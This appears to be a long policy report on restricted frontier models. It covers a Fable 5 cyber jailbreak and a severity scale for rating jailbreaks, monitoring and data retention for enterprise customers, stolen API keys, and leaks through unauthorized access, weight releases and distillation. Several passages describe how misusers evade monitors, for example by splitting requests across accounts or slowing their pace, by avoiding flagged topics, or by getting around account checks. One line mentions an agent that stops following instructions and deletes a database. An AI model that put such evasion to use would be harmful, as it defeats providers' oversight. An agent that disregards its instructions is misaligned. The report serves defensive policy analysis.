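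### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic's main defense was that the jailbreak gave nobody anything new. It tried the tasks from the Amazon report on weaker models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, these particular results gave users no uplift over what weaker models could do.

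Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check. The comparison's limited scope is a better reason for doubt. It covers only what the researchers obtained, not what the same jailbreak would have produced against harder targets, where Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin. Officials may have worried that it could reach further.

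Anthropic's description also became slightly less reassuring. On June 12, it said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, previously known flaws. On June 30, it also mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, so by that standard the safeguards did fail once. But defenders often write such code to confirm that a flaw is real, and Haiku could have written this example too.

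Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupted legitimate users more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

By September, Anthropic had relaxed its restrictions. Users may now look for flaws with Fable 5.1 in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in finished programs, because someone working without the source is more likely to be an attacker. The policy also permits some inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained would probably no longer count as a jailbreak.

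### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

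- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if the sum seems to understate the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while getting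 a model to produce a database attack that common tutorials already teach is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell as an example. This severe flaw in widely used logging software became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw either then or today. The table shows how the published rules apply in each case.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, since Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw | Zero, since every scanner detects it |
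| Breadth | Zero if the technique finds only this flaw, higher if it finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | High if it works on the first or second try | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Full score if the technique is public, zero if a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Not scored |
| Level | Depends on the sum, and assessors may raise it | CJS-0 |

If a trusted researcher in 2021 had a secret technique that worked immediately but found only Log4Shell, the technique would score on two of the four measures. That seems too low for a flaw that put so much software at risk. The rule for raising the level covers this case because Anthropic's listed reasons include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique behind it is narrow.

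The model does the same thing in both columns, and only the other available tools differ. The rule gives the Amazon report a CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that every model it tested could do the same. The scale therefore builds in the argument Anthropic had just made in its own defense. I think any sensible scale has to consider uplift, but giving a zero whenever other tools can do the same makes the rating depend on which tools are chosen for comparison. It also depends on whether assessors judge the outputs someone has already obtained or those the technique could produce.

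CNAS proposed four measures a few days before Anthropic published its criteria. Three closely match Anthropic's, but Anthropic's scale has no separate score for the fourth, depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. AISI's results on Fable 5 differed by depth. CNAS also wants government bodies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before officials decide how to respond. Had this been done in June, a neutral party would have made the comparison that Anthropic made itself.

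In June Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The second claim is weaker, because a universal jailbreak known only to a few trusted testers would score low on discoverability, so it might not be rated critical. That lower rating would fairly reflect the danger on the day of the test, but the danger could rise overnight if someone published the technique.

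Other developers have taken up the idea of a shared scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating modeled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

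## Is a dangerous model safer when only organizations can use it?

Selling a dangerous model only to organizations makes it safer if each customer limits who can use it and someone can spot patterns across those users' requests. Otherwise, the restriction keeps out anonymous individuals but may hide misuse, because large customers often ask the provider to store nothing, and some give their own customers access to the model. Hidden misuse matters most for versions with reduced safeguards, because their users often don't need a jailbreak.

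### What an organization offers the provider

A company that buys access has a registered name, an address and a bank account, so the provider knows whom to sue and whom to cut off. The contract can limit what the company uses the model for and make it responsible for what its staff do. For instance, OpenAI holds customers with zero data retention responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. An administrator decides which employees get access and can revoke it. The company also has a reason of its own to prevent misuse, since it could lose a tool its business depends on.

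An employer can often check things that the provider can't. A bank, for example, knows which systems its testers are supposed to attack this week, and it can ask them about anything odd. Many large companies already watch for dishonest employees. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the companies Anthropic consulted now want help monitoring AI agents too.

Background checks and the threat of dismissal should also mean fewer misusers. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of the public would misuse a model, but only 1 in 10,000 employees of approved companies would. A million public users would include 1,000 misusers. If 200 companies each gave 500 employees access, there would be 10 misusers. These rates are invented, but the real rate is probably also lower among employees.

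### One customer, thousands of users

Those 200 contracts cover 100,000 people, and the provider may not know most of their names. Some may be contractors, whom a company usually knows less well than its own staff. Outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a vendor.

Automated agents also work under the company's account, often without anyone approving each request, and they can do harm that no employee intended. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

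A company may also build the model into a product. If a software firm sells a coding assistant built on the model to 3,000 businesses, all their requests reach the provider through the firm's account. Unless the firm labels requests by user, the provider can't tell which ones came from the same person. The resellers described earlier created the same problem, although this firm is doing nothing wrong.

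OpenAI rules this out for members of its Daybreak program, who may not resell their access or build it into products. A security firm may still test a client's systems with the client's explicit permission, but it can't give the client access to the model. If a company wants to build something for outside users, OpenAI directs it to a separate partner program.

Someone has to look at the traffic to catch a company that deliberately breaks the ban. The ban also covers only Daybreak access, so companies can still build products on ordinary models with the usual safeguards. People the provider has banned can regain access to those models through such products, as customers of the biology platform described earlier could.

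### Why misuse is harder to see without stored data

Providers store most API customers' requests and answers for a while. OpenAI, for example, normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Under zero data retention, automated systems check each request and answer, and the provider then discards both. The provider can still block an openly harmful request, but it can't compare that request with the same user's earlier ones.

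Suppose one employee in 1,000 misuses the model, and every employee sends 400 requests a month. Suppose also that a weak warning sign, such as a question about an outdated server, appears in 1% of an honest employee's requests and 5% of a misuser's.

| | Judging each request alone | Counting warning signs over a month |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a flag | One warning sign | At least 12 warning signs from one person |
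| Honest employees flagged | Nearly all, at some point | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Misusers flagged | Nearly all | About 98% |
| Chance that a given flag points to a misuser | About 0.5% | Slightly over 50% |

A provider can't ban people over a flag that is wrong 99.5% of the time, but it could reasonably investigate one that is wrong about half the time.

A provider that kept only a count of warning signs and deleted the text of the requests would have to decide in advance which signs to count, and it couldn't reread old requests when a new one raised suspicion. An investigator also couldn't tell from the count whether twelve warnings came from an attack or from someone replacing old servers.

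Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that shows up only across many requests, such as espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns, and a user sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Misusers can also spread their work over several accounts. If the misuser in the table used 20 accounts, each would show about one warning sign a month, and the provider would have to link the accounts to get a useful count.

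Cloud platforms can divide the evidence further. Many companies use AI models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where they already keep their data. Offering a model this way doesn't have to widen access. Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a list of approved organizations and in a single region (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). OpenAI also offers GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to Daybreak Red members through Bedrock.

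But the developer may not hold the records. Anthropic says that when a company uses Claude through Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. Someone who misused Claude through accounts on both platforms and on Anthropic's own would leave part of the evidence with each company, and none of them might have enough to notice a pattern.

### Retention and monitoring in 2026

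Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of conversations on June 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covers Mythos-class models, including Fable, on every platform that offers them. Other Claude models keep their earlier terms unless Anthropic decides they are similarly capable. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each time they look. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

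A 30-day window is long enough to catch many campaigns, but someone misusing the model slowly could avoid detection. If they spread the 400 requests in the example over ten months, each window would contain only about two warning signs, fewer than the four an ordinary employee produces.

Many customers found the rule hard to accept, especially those in regulated industries that strictly limit who may see legal or medical records. On August 19 OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. Thirteen days after the preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Competition may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, which probably took longer than two weeks.

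The two systems work in similar ways:

1. The customer's requests and answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems look through them for patterns of misuse. EFS checks a rolling window of recent traffic, including for signs that someone has stolen the company's credentials.
3. If they find a pattern, they send an alert. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI reads the conversations, though an OpenAI customer can choose to share them, for example to appeal a decision.

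The main difference is who gets the alert. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it goes to the customer as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must therefore find staff to handle the alerts. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

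EFS should work well against a thief or a dishonest employee, because the customer wants to catch them too. It looks much weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic's announcement says that flags go to the customer, whose people "take it from there", and mentions no separate warning to Anthropic. OpenAI would get a signal even if the customer ignored the alert. But OpenAI may not learn much from that signal if the customer is a penetration-testing firm, whose honest work could set off cyber alerts constantly. To find out more, OpenAI would have to ask the firm it suspected.

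Neither announcement says how much misuse the system catches. Both systems are now available to some customers, and the older arrangements continue alongside them.

| Arrangement | Status in late November 2026 | Who can act on a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | In force since June 9, with exceptions | Anthropic, which can review flagged conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Public beta for eligible organizations, not yet on Microsoft Foundry | The customer |
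| OpenAI's ordinary zero data retention | Available to approved customers | OpenAI, but its systems judge each interaction alone |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Available to zero-retention customers who set up their own storage | The customer and OpenAI |

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the start of the EFS beta on November 24. According to Pogorelec, the cloud company runs the monitoring on Bedrock and Google Cloud, so the evidence there remains divided between companies.

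### The remaining exceptions

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until EFS was ready. It made a similar exception for Mythos 5.2, limited to eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention. The Mythos exception is more worrying because it combines a model with reduced safeguards and the least monitoring. However, these organizations have passed Anthropic's vetting, and the exception should end as EFS becomes available to them.

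OpenAI is stricter with GPT‑6 Cyber, its most specialized cyber model. A project that uses it with zero data retention must also have Private Safety Processing set up.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models. It then either keeps encrypted logs, which its staff can read only if the law requires them to, or lets staff review conversations that its classifiers flag. It uses the second option only when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. OpenAI notifies the customer in writing before doing either, which is fair to honest companies but also gives a dishonest one time to stop or move elsewhere.

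AI companies keep some data even under zero data retention. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. Anthropic keeps files that customers upload through one of its API features until the customers delete them. Neither exception would help much in detecting a hacking campaign.

Customers who don't want a provider to monitor them can run an open model on their own machines, where no AI provider sees their requests. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that more companies were turning to open models to keep control of their data. Strict retention rules could therefore reduce monitoring overall, if enough customers found an open model good enough for their work.

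### Stolen corporate keys

Contracts and vetting don't help if the person using the account has no connection to the customer. Software usually identifies itself to an AI service with an API key, which works like a long password. Without further checks, anyone who copies the key can send requests that appear to come from the customer.

The best-documented case involves a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using a customer's stolen key to create sexualized images of celebrities with an AI image generator. It revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Customers had left these keys exposed on a public platform.

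Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which some members built tools, others supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price, and the users made images with them. Microsoft alleges that the network created thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of color.

Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court order allowed it to seize a website that the network relied on. Members then began blaming one another, and some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but kept their names private to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. In May it said it was referring other people to law enforcement and had helped the affected customers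 improve their security. Microsoft did not mention any arrests or convictions at that time.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says that three of the network's users didn't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. They may just have wanted a good model without paying for it, rather than forbidden images. The complaint also alleges that members had tools for reaching several other companies' AI services, so revoking Microsoft's keys alone would not have shut the network down.

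The network used keys that belonged to legitimate customers, and those customers' contracts didn't stop a stranger with a copy of the key. Microsoft's content filters still applied, and the users had to work to get around them. Someone who stole access to a version with reduced safeguards would face fewer obstacles. That is a good reason for the hardware security keys and approved network addresses that OpenAI requires for some Daybreak access.

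By 2026 this kind of theft was called LLMjacking (from "large language model"). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consulting business. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reported that some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. These victims included banks and other financial, retail, technology and transportation companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. According to David's *LLMjacking* (2026), the total reached $1 million for some victims before anyone cut off the access. David also describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited AI use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

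Business Standard (2026), reporting on a case from August, explained that the valuable target is the company's existing relationship with an AI provider, so these thieves may not care about the company's data. Selling only to organizations could make that relationship more valuable, since criminals who can't buy access to a model have more reason to steal it.

A large theft shows up on the bill even under zero data retention, because the provider still measures usage, but a small one may go unnoticed. At the list price of Mythos 5.2, $50 buys a million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) and more than a million tokens of input. A company that spends $10,000 a day on AI probably wouldn't notice an extra $50. Anthropic says it has seen misuse involving stolen business credentials and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Customers who ask for zero data retention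 to protect their secrets may therefore make it easier for a thief to use their accounts without being detected.

### When the contract helps

Two companies could sign the same contract for the same reduced-safeguard model. One might be a bank that gives access to 40 named testers on company devices. Automated systems compare their requests over time, and the bank's security team investigates the alerts. The other might be a software firm that puts the model inside a product with 50,000 users and has zero data retention and no monitoring across requests.

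The bank's contract clearly lowers exposure to misuse compared with general release of the same version, because few people can use the model and someone who knows them and their work is checking for misuse. The software firm's contract mainly reduces what the provider can see. If those 50,000 people had opened ordinary accounts, the provider would have had separate records for each of them and could have kept the usual safeguards on.

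Many customers fall between the two. A provider can make them more like the bank by forbidding customer-facing use, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, and by making monitoring a condition of zero data retention, as it does with GPT‑6 Cyber. The provider also needs to be notified of serious alerts, in case the customer itself is misusing the model.

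## How do restricted models leak?

Restricted models leak when outsiders gain access to them, when someone copies their weights, or when another developer trains a model on their answers (distillation). The original developer can cut off outsiders once it notices them, but it can't take back copied weights or undo the other developer's training. Distillation reproduces only part of a model's ability, while the weights contain all of it.

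News reports often use "leak" for all three. For instance, readers could take the headline "A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) to mean that the model file got out, but the story is about people who used the model on its servers.

### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private Discord channel began using Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. The channel's members hunt for information about unreleased AI models.

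One of the unauthorized users of Anthropic's Mythos model had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reprints much of the Bloomberg story, says the group made an educated guess about where Anthropic hosted Mythos. Details exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers with training, made the guess easier. The group did not have to break through Anthropic's defenses. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the weak point as the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls of a vendor that held credentials.

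The group used Mythos regularly but reportedly kept to tasks such as building simple websites. It avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. It also claimed to have access to several other unreleased Anthropic models.

All of this comes from one unnamed person, apparently the contract worker, and from material the group showed Bloomberg. The group's live demonstration is good evidence that it had access, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the group ever asked for attack code. The person who described the group as harmless had an obvious reason to do so.

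Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments." It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had revoked the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. No published finding seems to have settled these questions since.

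If the reports are right, the contractor's permissions weren't limited to particular models, or the limits didn't work. Someone cleared to evaluate one model could use a far more dangerous one after working out where it was. Checking permission for each model separately would fix this, because an outsider who knew a model's location still couldn't use it.

The group's caution also shows a limit of monitoring. A classifier that detects attack code won't flag someone building a website, so a provider that wants to catch intruders also has to check who is connecting and from where. The caution probably reduced the harm too, because a group that avoids hacking requests to stay hidden gets little use out of a hacking model. But an intruder who needed only one valuable answer could accept the risk of discovery.

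A developer can in principle revoke leaked access, but only after someone notices the leak. This group had access for at least two weeks, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that it reportedly still did. In that time, a skilled attacker could have used the model to find flaws that would remain useful after Anthropic closed the account.

The incident soon came up in the debate over who should get Mythos. A congressional letter released by Rep. Latta's office mentions it and calls for clear and consistent criteria for when developers should expand, limit or delay access. The letter also notes reports that the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to more organizations.

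### Testers who share access on purpose

In November 2024, some of the artists testing OpenAI's unreleased video generator, Sora, opened their access to the public as a protest. OpenAI had invited hundreds of artists to try the model. The protesters complained that they were doing unpaid testing and publicity work for a very rich company, and that OpenAI had to approve any video before they could share it. They set up a page where anyone could type a description and get a video back. The page sent these requests to OpenAI through the testers' own access.

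OpenAI paused access for all testers after about three hours. The leak did little lasting damage, because people kept any videos they had made but got no copy of the model, and OpenAI released Sora generally less than two weeks later.

OpenAI had presumably chosen these people for their talent, and they may all have been honest. They leaked because they objected to how the company was treating them, which a criminal background check wouldn't have caught. The shutdown was also fast because the protesters, unlike the Mythos group, wanted publicity.

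### Sending weights to approved people

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who had already downloaded the weights kept them. Within another week or so, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

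Meta's vetting may have worked well for nearly everyone it approved, but one dishonest or careless recipient was enough to leak the model. When an approved user of a hosted model shares a login, the leak is easier to contain, because outsiders have to keep using the developer's servers, where the developer can see them, limit them and eventually block them. Outsiders who get a copy of the model file never need to contact the developer again.

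The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a large model appeared online under the name "miqu". Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an older model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

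Mistral had given the file a watermark, a hidden mark that helps show where a copy came from. A watermark can discourage people from leaking a file and help the developer find out who did, but it can't undo the leak. Mensch didn't demand that the website remove the file, and he jokingly suggested that the poster credit Mistral.

Neither company lost much from its leak. LLaMA was far weaker than today's models, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download its successor. If Mythos leaked the same way, anyone who got the file could use its hacking skills without any of the safeguards on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI host their most restricted models, so vetted customers never receive a file they could pass on.

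Hosted models can still be stolen. In October 2022 intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sold access to an image generator, and its software and models soon appeared online. Larger developers protect their weights more heavily. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying a hypothetical one-terabyte set of weights would take almost 12 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

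AI developers are hard to defend, as events in October 2026 showed. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The agents, which belonged to outside researchers at Cathedral, reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including pay details and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and closed the route the same day.

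The break-in to the sales and personnel systems didn't expose the weights, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the weights would have stayed secure if Cathedral's agents had spent weeks trying to reach them. As with Mythos Preview, the intruders got in through another company's product.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a new model (the student) on a large number of answers from an existing model, so it doesn't require a stolen file or a vetted account. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation counts as leakage when another company does it without permission.

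Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic, they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer might reach that number in a few weeks, so quotas alone wouldn't have stopped these accounts, and Anthropic had to recognize them as a group.

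MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Staggering releases therefore gives a developer little protection, since a distiller can move to the newest model as soon as it is public.

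The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed later were larger. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of extracting 28 million responses. By September, Anthropic had identified seven Chinese labs that had run such campaigns and put one Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Better detection could also explain part of the increase.

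Some of the September methods avoid the usual account checks. Labs secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and so collected realistic questions with good answers. They also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. A lab that buys such records doesn't need a Claude account, so Anthropic can't ban it and has to find the reseller instead.

### How much does distillation transfer?

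People disagree about how much these companies gained, and the number of exchanges isn't enough to tell. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called the size of the performance benefit "the core question" raised by Anthropic's February report.

If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the copied text would total 32 billion tokens. Developers train large models on more than ten trillion tokens, so the copied text would make up less than half a percent of the training data. A company can't build a leading model from that alone, because it still needs chips, skilled researchers and a good model to start from.

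But a small amount of the right data can teach a model a skill. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own reasoning model, R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it on problems through trial and error.

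That is strong evidence that distillation can work, though the conditions were ideal. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, R1, so it could use the model's full reasoning and select the best examples. Answers in mathematics are also easy to check. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report are 20 times as many as DeepSeek used, but an outsider usually sees only a summary of Claude's reasoning.

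An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), reached a much more skeptical conclusion after training open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mainly picked up its confident style. They had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well.

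These results conflict less than they seem to, because a student model can learn a skill that the copied examples cover thoroughly, especially if the examples show the reasoning and the model already has the necessary knowledge. It learns much less about everything else. This would explain why the later campaigns targeted coding, tool use and reasoning instead of general conversation.

Newer evidence also suggests that a model's reasoning is important for distillation. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work. Students that saw the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. Anthropic had noticed Moonshot trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning later in its campaign.

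None of this shows how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from copying. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the labs can do that. Anthropic competes with the labs, so it has a commercial reason to attribute their success to Claude, and they have an equally good reason to play down the copying. The labs went to a lot of trouble to get the data, which suggests that they at least thought it was useful.

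### Do the copies contain the dangerous capabilities?

The Alibaba campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Anthropic offers to the public, not Mythos. A student model trained on a public model's answers gets few examples of the work that the public model's safeguards block. Those safeguards therefore protect against distillation as well as direct misuse, but only for skills that the student model can't learn from harmless examples.

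Hacking skill depends heavily on programming skill, which can be learned from public models. OpenAI said it protects its models' reasoning to prevent the transfer of dual-use skills, such as offensive security. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese company, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

Training a student model on a teacher's answers about code doesn't copy the teacher's classifiers or account monitoring, and the student learns to refuse only if its developer trains it to. Anthropic says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards adequate for their abilities. If a company also publishes the student's weights, as several of these labs do with their models, anyone can download the skills it copied through many fake accounts and remove any remaining refusals.

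### Countermeasures and their cost

Anthropic reported in October that, based on early evidence, new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by roughly 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the equivalent figure of 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of extracted reasoning.

If the reduction applied evenly to exchanges, the top of that range, 99%, would shrink the Alibaba campaign from 151 million exchanges to 1.5 million. The bottom, 90%, would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected together in the February case. The new methods may work best in their first months, because distillers will look for ways around them.

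OpenAI has also concentrated on hiding the reasoning. In its own attack tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT‑6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT‑6.2 Astra. OpenAI now checks whether the model leaks its reasoning into the requests it sends to other software. It also discards protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier part of the conversation.

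O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. An agent's reasoning often shows the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone who can't see it may notice only after the agent has deleted a database. This is a real drawback, and it mostly affects honest customers. A developer could show more of the reasoning to organizations it has vetted, but then a leak from one of them would also be more useful to a distiller.

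### More partners, more leaks

An access leak becomes more likely as more organizations get access. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview and that a leak "was bound to happen." He also concluded that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the Discord group's success.

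Here is an invented example. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, and that the partners' leaks are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that none of *n* partners leaks is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

The chance of a leak somewhere rises with the number of partners, even if each partner stays equally careful. It is 11% for 12 partners, the number The Next Web gives for Glasswing's launch (counting Anthropic itself), and 39% for 50. It is 87% for 200, about as many as had access by June according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

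Real partners' risks aren't independent, since many partners use the same contractors, cloud platforms and sign-in software. Suppose half of each partner's 1% risk comes from its own staff and systems, and the other half from one vendor that serves them all.

| Partners | Chance of at least one leak if all are independent | The same if half the risk comes from a shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 6% |
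| 50 | 39% | 23% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% |

Sharing a vendor makes a leak less likely, because only one vendor could fail instead of 200. But a failure at that vendor exposes all the partners at once. A developer that looked only at the chance of any leak would prefer the shared vendor, which might be the wrong choice.

Leaks can also cause further leaks. The Mercor breach exposed details that later helped the Discord group find Mythos. But developers usually tighten their controls after a leak, which makes another leak less likely.

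Partners also differ in size, and a bank with 5,000 users has more people who might share a login than a charity with five. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 5,000 people is 39%, whether they work for one company or 50. Limiting the number of users, as Anthropic does in its upper cyber tiers, can therefore reduce the risk of a leak as much as limiting the number of partners.

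Nobody knows the true rate, and it may not be close to 1%. Mythos Preview leaked on its first day, through someone who evaluated models for a contractor. A count of Glasswing's partners might not have included that contractor, so a developer should also count the vendors, testers and suppliers with access to the model.

### Leakage by tier

The table compares the five tiers, along with the older practice of sending weights to approved people.

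| Tier | Access | Weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open waitlist | Of little concern, since outsiders can sign up themselves | Stay with the developer unless someone breaks in | Slow at first, because new accounts arrive gradually |
| Closed beta | Testers may share it, as with Sora | Safe if hosted, but a tester who gets the file can leak it, as with Mistral | Limited by the small number of accounts |
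| Vetted-user program | Serious, because outsiders may reach a version with fewer safeguards | Stay with the developer unless someone breaks in | Few accounts, but their answers cover work that the public version refuses |
| Rate-limited API | Common through resellers and fake accounts, but the usual safeguards still apply | Stay with the developer unless someone breaks in | The main route, as in the campaigns against Claude |
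| Organization-only sales | Possible through staff, vendors and stolen keys | Safe if hosted, but at risk if the customer runs its own copy | Hard to spot, because large customers normally send many requests |
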